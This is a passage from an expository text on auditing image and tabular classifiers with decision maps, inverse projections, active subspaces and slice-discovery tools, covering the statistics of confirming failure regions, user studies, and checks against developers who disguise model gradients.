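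If the boundary is flat, it is typically √(n/2) times as far away in a random plane through an input as it is in the full n-dimensional input space. That is about 20 times as far for 784 dimensions and 39 times for 3,072. With 784 dimensions, the factor lies between 11 and 87 for 90% of random planes. If the true distance is 1 and the picture extends 5 units from the input in each direction, nearly every such picture will be a single colour.

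Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved more generally, in *Robustness of classifiers*, that the distance to a flat boundary within a random m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space is about √(n/m) times the true distance. Even a search confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore find a boundary at about ten times the true distance.

Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, but the guarantee is weak for a plane. With 784 inputs and a probability of 80%, the guarantee applies only if the boundary is so flat that a ball with a radius about 100,000 times the distance to the boundary fits against it on each side. They nevertheless report that their estimates were very accurate for the deep networks they tested.

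### Why a curved map is still only a surface

These figures describe random flat planes. A decision map follows the data, so it may do better, but it still can't fill the input space. Close to a pixel p, a smooth function s behaves like

s(p + h) ≈ s(p) + J(p)h,

where h is a small step in the picture. The Jacobian J(p) has two columns, so small steps can reach only two independent directions in input space.

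A counting argument extends this from one pixel to the whole picture. Divide the picture into N by N small squares. A smooth s stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, so it maps each square into a box whose sides are proportional to 1/N. With n inputs, each box has a volume proportional to 1/N^n, so the N² boxes have a total volume proportional to N^(2−n). For ten inputs, each doubling of N divides this total by 256. The boxes contain the whole surface however large N is, so the surface has zero volume.

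Smoothness matters here. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, point out that a continuous curve can fill a square completely, as Giuseppe Peano showed in 1890, so an inverse projection could in principle fill a space with more dimensions. They therefore measured what existing methods do. (Even a space-filling map would not remove the practical limit, because a picture with 90,000 pixels shows only 90,000 inputs.)

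### Measuring the surface

Wang and Telea began with three-dimensional data, for which they could draw the whole decision boundary. They trained six types of classifier on three measurements of flowers from two iris species, classified every cell of a 150 by 150 by 150 grid, and plotted the surfaces that DBM, SDBM and DeepView produced in the same space. Each surface passed through the data and crossed the true decision boundary roughly at right angles. The line between two colours on a decision map therefore shows only the curve where the surface cuts the boundary. The decision tree assigned two separate zones to one species, but only the DBM map showed both.

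For data with more inputs, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. They applied PCA to the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. For points on a flat sheet, the count is 2. The table compares the original data with the same data after projection to the plane and back.

| Data set | Inputs | Original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
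|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 10 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Artificial clusters | 30 | 26.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Motion-sensor recordings | 561 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The estimates for the original data are rough. The clusters with 100 inputs actually vary in 100 dimensions, and earlier studies estimated 13 to 33 dimensions for the digits. But the reduction after projection is much larger than these errors.

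The team also applied the method to the inputs behind a grid of 500 by 500 pixels. For DBM and SDBM, the estimated dimension was exactly 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView, it averaged 2.2 and reached 9 near some data points, but the high values also fell to nearly 2 when the team sampled those areas more finely. DeepView's surface is crumpled, and coarse sampling makes a crumpled surface appear to have more dimensions than it does.

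Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, added three more inverse projections and changed the estimate to count only directions that each explain at least 1% of the variance. The estimate for the digits fell to 20.0, within the range of the earlier studies. For digits projected to two dimensions and mapped back, the estimate was 4.7 with DBM, 2.5 with SDBM and 7.6 with DeepView.

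Two of the added methods, RBF and iLAMP, return every data point exactly, but they too produce surfaces between the data points. The third, iMDS, had an estimated dimension of 28.7 for the digits, well above two, but the digits it rebuilt were noise, with an error about 17 million times that of DBM. On the artificial clusters, further analysis showed that its output was a plane with random scatter around it.

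### One classifier, several maps

Each inverse projection gives a different surface, and therefore a different map of the same classifier. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but in the 2025 comparison DeepView and iLAMP showed it as jagged lines and disconnected zones because their uneven surfaces crossed it many times. An auditor who saw only these maps might conclude that the classifier was erratic.

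The decision tree produced the opposite error. In the repeat of the iris experiment, none of the six methods, not even DBM, showed both zones of the divided species. DBM's result may have changed because it used a different projection this time. Every colour on these maps was correct for its input, but the surface missed one of the zones.

Wang and Telea found that DBM and SDBM produce smooth surfaces that miss many data points, while DeepView and iLAMP stay closer to the data but produce surfaces with sharp creases. They recommend the smoother methods, or UMAP with RBF, because those maps are easier to interpret. However, they tested classifiers that they expected to have smooth zones. With a large network, nobody knows in advance whether a jagged zone comes from the surface or from the model, and a smooth surface that lies farther from the data could miss a failure near the data.

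The choice also affects comparisons between two versions of a model. DBM, SDBM, iLAMP and RBF use the same surface for both versions, so any change in the colours comes from the model. DeepView computes a new surface for each classifier, so it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the model or the surface.

### When the data occupy few dimensions

Restricting a two-dimensional map to realistic inputs helps a lot, but the map still misses too much. Random pixel values almost never look like a digit, so real digits occupy a small part of the input space, perhaps with only 13 dimensions. If a failure region spans half the data's range in each of those dimensions, a slice along two of them with the other 11 fixed at random meets it with probability 2^−11, or 1 in 2,048. A random plane within the 13 dimensions would capture, on average, 15% of the squared length of the gradient's component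 along the data.

The reply holds when the data are close to two-dimensional. *MultiInv* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an input from its distances to known data points, much as satellite navigation finds a position. It measures those distances in the picture. The table shows the method's average squared error on held-out data when the picture is made with a projection that tries to preserve distances.

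| Data set | Inputs | Directions that explain 95% of the variance | Error of MultiInv | Errors of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial plane | 3 | 2 | 0.0002–0.0003 | 0.0002–0.0006 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.003–0.004 |
| Seismic activity in a coal mine | 24 | about 7 | 7.6–8.2 | 0.009–0.16 |
| Bank customers | 63 | about 29 | 7.5–10.2 | 0.06–0.07 |

MultiInv depends on accurate distances in the picture, so it fails badly when two dimensions can't preserve them. The other methods did much better, but their errors were also larger on the last two data sets than on the first two. Errors on different data sets aren't strictly comparable, so this only weakly supports the reply's condition.

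Even when two directions explain 95% of the variance, the model may depend on the other 5%. A chest drain covers few pixels of an X-ray and probably adds little to the variance, yet Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier performed much worse on patients without one. High explained variance also doesn't help against attackers, who can choose inputs unlike any real data.

### Moving the surface through the space

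Another response is to let the user move the surface. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) observe in *LCIP* that a projection keeps two numbers per input and loses the rest of the information. They train an encoder to summarise the lost information as a code z of 16 numbers, and a decoder D to rebuild the input from its position and z. They also train a third network to predict the position from z, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail, so that z contains only what the position leaves out. For handwritten digits placed by t-SNE, z explained 1% of the variation in position with this training and 89% without it.

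To draw a fixed map, the method estimates a code z(p) for every pixel from the codes of the data points. The user can then choose a source pixel p₀, a target data point with code z_t, and a strength α:

s(p) = D(p, z(p) + α · K(p) · (z_t − z(p₀))), with K(p) = exp(−‖p − p₀‖² / 2σ²).

At α = 0, this is an ordinary inverse projection. As α increases, the surface around p₀ moves towards the target, and σ sets how far the effect spreads. For the digits, the position mostly determined which digit appeared, and the code determined the style of writing. An auditor who suspects that a classifier fails on slanted digits can choose a slanted zero as the target and watch the decision map change as digits of every class become more slanted.

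The team measured the effect by moving the surface through 50 values of α. The intrinsic dimension was about 2 for the fixed surface and about 3 for all the inputs together, so one target adds roughly one dimension. Covering 13 dimensions this way would take about eleven targets, and trying every combination of 50 values of α for each would require about 5 × 10^18 maps. The number of maps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is also why a full grid is impossible.

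LCIP is therefore useful if the auditor already suspects a particular kind of variation and has an example of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell what the control will change, and that the method can only produce blends of its samples. All 15 participants in a study transferred a dog's smile to other dogs, but they generally failed to transfer it to a cat. The generated images were at least plausible, since participants were right only 40% of the time when asked which of 20 images were real. The team showed moving decision maps for an artificial data set with three inputs, but did not test whether the maps help people find failures.

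### Directions in which the model is sensitive

LCIP and the argument about few dimensions both rely on how the data vary. Active subspaces instead use the model's gradients to find the directions in which its output changes most. For a model f, the method computes the matrix

C = the average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs x,

and finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) explains that each eigenvalue is the average squared rate of change of f along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the gradient, so

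(λ1 + λ2) / (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)

is the share of it that the best flat plane can carry. Two directions suffice if this share is close to 1 and there is a large drop from λ2 to λ3. A share near 2/n means that the best plane is no better than a random one.

For example, take the function

f = (x1 + x2)² + 2x3 + 0.15x4²,

with inputs that vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. Its gradient is (2(x1 + x2), 2(x1 + x2), 2, 0.3x4). The average of each squared input is 1/3, and the products of different inputs average to zero, so

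| C | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The eigenvalues are 5.33 for the direction in which x1 and x2 rise together, 4 for x3, 0.03 for x4, and 0 for the direction in which x1 rises as x2 falls. A slice along the first two directions captures 99.7% of the average squared gradient. The best slice along two of the original inputs, x1 and x3, captures only 71%. Averaging the gradient itself would give (0, 0, 2, 0), because the positive and negative rates for each of x1 and x2 cancel.

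Many functions have no such plane. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives the example of the squared distance from the centre, for which all eigenvalues are equal. The toy classifier's score has the same form, so in a version with 784 inputs, no plane would be better than a random one.

An auditor can estimate C from gradients at a sample of inputs, which resembles applying PCA to the gradients (*Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions*, 2024). If gradients aren't available, an auditor can use the method in *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, 2015), which works with partial measurements of each gradient. Each measurement takes two queries, however many dimensions the input has.

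The main weakness of active subspaces for finding failures is that their eigenvalues are averages. The 0.03 for x4 comes from a gentle slope across the whole range. A function could have the same eigenvalue if it were flat along x4 for 9,997 of every 10,000 inputs and had a slope of 10 for the other three. A sample of 1,000 gradients would miss all of those steep inputs 74% of the time. Only an eigenvalue of exactly zero means that f never changes along a direction, and even that applies only to the inputs included in the average. Active subspaces are therefore an adequate reply when the auditor wants a picture of the model's overall behaviour and two eigenvalues dominate. To study a suspicious region, the auditor should average only over inputs from that region.

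### Why a search can succeed where a picture shows nothing

An optimisation algorithm can follow the full gradient at each step, so it doesn't have to choose two directions in advance. If a flat boundary is at distance 1 from a 28 by 28 image, a single step along the gradient can reach it, but a 90,000-pixel plot of a typical random plane through the image shows only one colour unless it extends about 20 units from it.

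A search can also work without gradients. Suppose the ten-input model that fails when all its inputs are in the upper half also has a slightly larger error with each input that enters the upper half. An auditor who knows the correct answers can then move one input at a time and keep every change that increases the error. This finds the failure region within about ten queries, compared with the 766 slices needed for a 95% chance of finding it. But if the error stays at zero until all ten inputs are in the upper half, single changes don't show which way to move, and the auditor can only guess at random, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per guess.

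A random plane through a real image classifier's input space often misses nearby decision boundaries. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* starts from a correctly classified CIFAR-10 photograph and searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It then repeats the search, with each new direction perpendicular to all previous ones. Over 50 directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the increase in the first few. For a normally trained network, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth. A random plane would show almost nothing of the subspace these directions span, because on average only 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of a random direction's squared length lies within it.

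Such a search finds inputs where the prediction changes, but those inputs may never occur in use, and the search doesn't show how far a failure extends. The same study therefore uses the search results to choose which planes to plot. Each plane has one axis along a direction found by the search and also contains the farthest boundary point among random samples from the subspace. In most of these plots the boundary stays close to the input image between the two directions, but in some it bulges well away, which the distances along the search directions would not have revealed.

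## From a suspicious region to a confirmed failure

A map can show that a model behaves oddly in some part of its input space, but it rarely shows that the model is wrong there. Most maps don't show what the correct outputs would be, and many of the inputs they display never occur in practice. An auditor who draws enough maps will also find something odd in one of them by chance. An odd region therefore only suggests a failure, and the auditor has to test the model there on real cases with known answers.

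### From a patch of colour to a test

Imagine a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and errs on 3% of its test cases. Its decision map has a small "healthy" island inside the pneumonia zone, and the images behind those pixels look like dark X-rays taken from the side. The auditor can test this suspicion in five steps:

1. Describe the region in terms of inputs, for example as side views with an average brightness below 0.3. Someone who knows neither the diagnosis nor the model's prediction should be able to decide whether an X-ray belongs. Map coordinates won't do, because another projection would put the same X-rays elsewhere.
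2. Check that realistic inputs fall in the region. If 1,000 of a hospital's last 50,000 X-rays match the description, the region accounts for 2% of use. If none match, the island may be an artefact of the inverse projection, or the model may fail only on images that nobody takes.
3. Gather fresh labelled cases. The auditor draws matching X-rays at random, and doctors who haven't seen the model's predictions diagnose them. If the diagnoses came from the same source as the training labels, any mistakes they share would stay hidden.
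4. Compare the error rate in the region with the rate on other X-rays that the same doctors diagnosed.
5. Repeat the exercise with another map and a retrained model.

The fresh cases settle whether the deployed model fails in the region. A second map, made with a different projection or slice, may show that the failure extends further than described. Retraining from different random weights helps find the cause. If the new model fails in the same place, the training data or the training method is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the failure may be an accident of one training run, but the deployed model still has it. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model and has to ask the developer to.

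### What 30 errors in 200 cases establish

Suppose the doctors diagnose 200 fresh side views and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, which is an error rate of 15%. The true rate in the region could be somewhat lower or higher. The Wilson interval contains every true rate r that satisfies

|r̂ − r| ≤ z · √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for r gives the two ends:

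(r̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With r̂ = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. Even its lower end is more than three times the overall error rate of 3%. The overall rate is also an estimate, but if it comes from 10,000 test cases, its interval is only 2.7% to 3.4%.

Errors in this region would matter in use. If hospitals run the classifier on a million X-rays a year and 2% of them are dark side-view images, it would make about 3,000 errors on those 20,000 images, compared with 600 at its overall error rate.

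The calculation assumes that the 200 cases are independent. If they come from 20 patients with ten X-rays each, and the errors on one patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as 36 independent cases. The interval then widens to about 7% to 30%. Pixels on a map are even less independent. Neighbouring pixels often stand for nearly identical inputs, so an island of 400 pixels may represent far fewer than 400 distinct failures.

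The auditor should also look at where the 30 errors lie. If 28 of them come from one make of scanner, the original description was too broad, and "dark side views from that scanner" is a better one. But this is a new hypothesis, so it needs to be tested on fresh cases.

### Why the first cases can't confirm the region

The labelled cases that drew attention to a region overstate its error rate, because the auditor chose the region for its errors. A model that errs at random on 3% of inputs has no failure regions. But if an auditor divides 10,000 test cases into 500 groups of 20, about ten groups will still contain three or more errors, an error rate of at least 15%. On fresh cases from those groups, the error rate would fall back to about 3%.

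Fresh cases don't give this protection if the auditor tests many regions and reports the worst. The table shows how many errors a region must have before chance is unlikely to explain them, if the true error rate is 3%. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by 20.

| Fresh cases per region | Errors needed if the auditor tests one region | Errors needed in each region if the auditor tests 20 |
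|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 200 | 11 | 15 |

Without the correction, the chance that at least one of 20 harmless regions reaches 11 errors in 200 cases is 56%. The 30 errors in the example are well above the corrected threshold. The corresponding 99.75% confidence interval for the error rate, which replaces the 95% interval, is 8.9% to 24.1%.

The correction depends on how many regions the auditor tests on fresh cases. An auditor who sees 20 suspicious regions on a map but tests only one can use the ordinary threshold, because the fresh cases played no part in choosing that region. If new cases are hard to get, the auditor can set aside half of the labelled data before drawing any maps and use that half only for the test.

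The same danger exists when people use pictures to improve a model. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins et al., 2020) reports a concern raised in a questionnaire with 27 respondents, most of them machine-learning practitioners or researchers. The concern was that people who steer a model's training by eye might "fish" for the results they want and so invalidate any claim of statistical significance.

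### Automatic searches for groups with many errors

An auditor with plenty of labelled data can form a hypothesis without a map, by using an algorithm to search the data for slices, or groups of similar cases, on which the model often fails. Researchers call this "slice discovery", and Liu, Bhatia and Fetit's method does it with medical images.

Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, needs a labelled data set, the model's predictions and an embedding of each input. An embedding is a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Domino takes its embeddings from models such as CLIP, which embed text in the same space. It then fits a mixture of groups to the data by maximising

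Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ.

Here j is a group, and z_i, y_i and ŷ_i are the embedding, correct class and predicted class of case i. The first two factors favour groups of similar inputs. The other two, weighted by γ, favour groups with the same kind of error, such as healthy patients whom the model classifies as ill. To describe a group in words, Domino subtracts the average embedding of a class from that of the group and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

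To find out how often this works, the team built 1,235 test settings with known weak groups. Some groups were rare in the training data and some had many wrong labels. In others, the model could rely on a feature that usually accompanied the right answer, as chest drains accompany pneumothorax. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs where the model could rely on an accompanying feature, it did worse than sorting the cases by correct and predicted class. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give practitioners a false sense of security, and say that standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data are still necessary.

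In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues look for visual features associated with errors. Their method, Barlow, takes features from a second network trained to resist adversarial changes, because people find such features easier to recognise. For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features most informative about errors and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep. Each path through the tree describes a group of images.

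For a standard ImageNet classifier, one tree split photographs of purses by a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The error rate was 30.9% for all purses and 41.8% for those with a weak buckle feature, which accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. The team both chose the feature and measured the error rates on ImageNet's training images, because each class has far more training images than validation images. An auditor would need fresh photographs of purses to confirm the difference. Even then, the missing buckle may not cause the errors, because purses without buckles may differ in other ways.

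| | Map over input space | Domino | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | queries to the model and a function s | labelled cases, predictions and suitable embeddings | labelled images, predictions and a second, robust network |
| Finds | unusual behaviour on displayed inputs, even where nobody has data | similar cases that share a type of error | visual features that go with a higher error rate |
| Misses | regions outside the picture, and usually whether an answer is wrong | groups absent from the data or scattered in the embedding | groups absent from the data, and failures its features don't capture |

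Neither search needs access to the audited model's internals, but both depend on correct labels and would miss a region where the labels repeat the model's mistakes. The approaches work well in sequence. If Domino finds a cluster of failures among dark X-rays, for example, the auditor can map brightness against camera angle to see how far the problem extends, including settings with no labelled cases.

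### Whether people draw the right conclusion

After an algorithm finds a group of failures, a person still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two search methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on images of five kinds of object. For comparison, they drew random samples of the network's errors. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 images and described, for each group, where the network seemed to do badly.

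The researchers then checked each description by searching for matching photographs and labelling up to 40 by hand. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had at least 15 matching photographs.

| Source of the images | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
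|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot both fitted significantly more images than those based on random errors, but only the Domino descriptions were significantly more likely to be correct. About half of the PlaneSpot descriptions were wrong, even though they fitted as many images as the Domino descriptions did. Across both methods, the number of images a description fitted had almost no correlation with whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

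Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause this problem by collecting errors. Suppose the data contain 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza and the network misses the broccoli in 60 of them, the same 30% as in its other broccoli photographs. An algorithm can fill a group of 20 entirely from those 60. Every image in the group then shows pizza and every prediction is wrong, so a viewer naturally blames the pizza. The viewer never sees the other 140 photographs, which would show that pizza makes no difference.

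People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and their descriptions meant the same thing for only a quarter of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced, while all three differed for 30%. An auditing team could use this disagreement by collecting several descriptions of a region and testing each one.

The matching photographs used in the check may have included some of the original images, because the researchers drew what they call a new sample from the same pool that the algorithms had searched. A harmless group could also pass the check by chance when the sample is small. With 15 matching photographs and an accuracy of 70% for the object, it would pass the 20-point threshold about 5% of the time.

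Earlier studies often didn't check people's conclusions. Singla and colleagues showed Barlow's trees to 14 practitioners at Microsoft. All could describe the features in at least one of two examples, and most thought the method could provide valuable insights. One wanted such analysis to be mandatory before deployment. But the study didn't test whether the practitioners' hypotheses were correct, as Johnson and colleagues point out.

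In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology trained a classifier of ten bird species on deliberately flawed data. All training photographs of Gila woodpeckers, for instance, contained a cactus, and the classifier learned to rely on the cactus. Eighteen practitioners then searched for faults with a tool that combined heatmaps, written descriptions of the features the classifier used and a table of its errors. The researchers could score the practitioners' answers because they had planted the faults.

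Participants found 3.5 faults on average, and some experienced participants found up to seven. A fault scored a full point only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. The average may overstate how well the tool works, since the published plots leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults and didn't want to look for them in the model's features. The study also had no group that worked without the tool, so it can't show how many faults the tool helped people find.

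Participants concentrated on visible errors and rarely considered that the model might give a right answer for a wrong reason, unless the researchers prompted them. One decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found support for this in several species and stopped looking for other faults. Some formed a hypothesis from very few images and went straight to a correction. An auditor reading a map could easily make the same mistakes.

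These weaknesses are common in research on visual tools. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visualisations meant to help people understand or improve machine-learning models. All 52 supported their tool with at least one case study, often with a few experts and a well-known data set. In several papers, the experts had also helped design the tool they evaluated. Only 19 papers described or measured what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight, and only eight measured how well users performed.

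A case study can show that a tool helped someone once, but showing that it helps on average takes many cases and a comparison with what experts achieve without it. Subramonyam and Hullman add that a claim about how a class of models generally behaves needs a test under new conditions. Their counts describe a sample of the field, since they chose the 52 papers from 76 that met their criteria and didn't aim for full coverage.

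Neither the Delft study nor Johnson and colleagues' experiment used decision maps or gradient fields, so their results apply to maps only by analogy. Machado and colleagues have not yet run a controlled study of their maps, and participants in the LCIP study edited images instead of looking for failures. In a suitable experiment, researchers would plant failure regions in several models and give all participants the same data and time, but only half of them maps. They would then test the participants' hypotheses on fresh cases, as auditors should. If 40% of participants found a region without maps and 60% found one with them, an experiment with one task per person would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

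### Gradients that a developer can disguise

So far the auditor's main risk has been an honest mistake, but a developer could also mislead the auditor on purpose. In principle, a developer can make a model's gradients look harmless without changing its predictions on realistic inputs, a problem that Anders and colleagues raised in 2020. This is possible because realistic inputs fill only a thin part of the input space. Suppose they all satisfy h(x) = 0 for some function h. Then the model

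f̃(x) = f(x) + c(x) · h(x)

has the same output as f on every realistic input, whatever function c the developer chooses. Its gradient on those inputs is

∇f̃(x) = ∇f(x) + c(x) · ∇h(x),

because the remaining term of the product rule contains h(x), which is zero. The added vector is perpendicular to the surface of realistic inputs, and c sets its length and sign.

For example, a lender's model might have a permitted input, x1, and a forbidden input, x2, that always have the same value for real applicants. The model f = x2 has the gradient (0, 1), which shows that it uses the forbidden input. Adding x1 − x2 turns it into f̃ = x1, with the gradient (1, 0). Every real applicant still gets the same score, including anyone the first model treated unfairly. In practice, two inputs rarely match exactly, so such a disguise would change real scores slightly.

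Taking differences between class scores doesn't solve this problem, because the manipulation changes the probabilities themselves, though only on unrealistic inputs. The manipulation can therefore also alter a map of predicted classes wherever s(p) isn't realistic. Differences do cancel the function that Srinivas and Fleuret add to every score, because that function leaves the probabilities unchanged everywhere.

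An auditor still has several checks:

- The part of the gradient that runs along the surface of realistic inputs can't change, because the output there stays the same. In the lender's case, both models change at the same rate when x1 and x2 rise together. An auditor can estimate the surface's directions by applying PCA to the nearest real inputs and keep only that part of each arrow. If handwritten digits vary in 13 dimensions, this discards the other 771, where a developer has the most freedom.
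- Larger steps can expose a disguise that works only close to the data. If the gradient suggests that an input has no effect but a realistic change to it alters the output, the arrow is misleading.
- An independently trained model with similar predictions but very different gradients is a reason to ask questions. It isn't proof of manipulation, since honest training runs differ too.
- Tests on real outcomes don't use gradients at all. The lender's two models treat the same applicants in the same way, so a comparison of rejection rates between groups gives the same result for both. An error rate on fresh cases is equally unaffected.

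These checks also assume that the model under audit is the same as the deployed model. An auditor can test this by sending the same inputs to both and comparing the answers.

### Warning the people who use the model

Once an auditor has confirmed a failure region, the people who use the model need to know about it, and few of them will explore a map. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue that visualisation research has concentrated on increasing trust among motivated users, while many people now trust models too much. They have seen clinicians accept a model's predictions without question when the research team knew that some were wrong. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a tool that warns only users who ask questions will not reach those who most need the warning.

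Their agenda therefore proposes displays that show a model's weaknesses without any interaction. These include galleries of failure cases, new views of decision surfaces that show where a model relies on accidental patterns, and clearer signs of uncertainty and of declining performance after release. For the pneumonia classifier, such a display might mark each dark side view with a note that the model got 30 of 200 similar X-rays wrong. The agenda sets out research questions and reports no tests of these ideas.

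One existing system that recommends treatments for head and neck cancer uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon to show how much data supported the recommendation. It also displays a second prediction alongside, based on the most similar patients, to make the clinician pause. The designers considered plain text warnings, which they compare to ineffective legal disclaimers, and more prominent markers, which hid the prediction. The gallery of similar patients was a favourite of the people who helped build the system, but wider audiences neither used the gallery nor saw its value.
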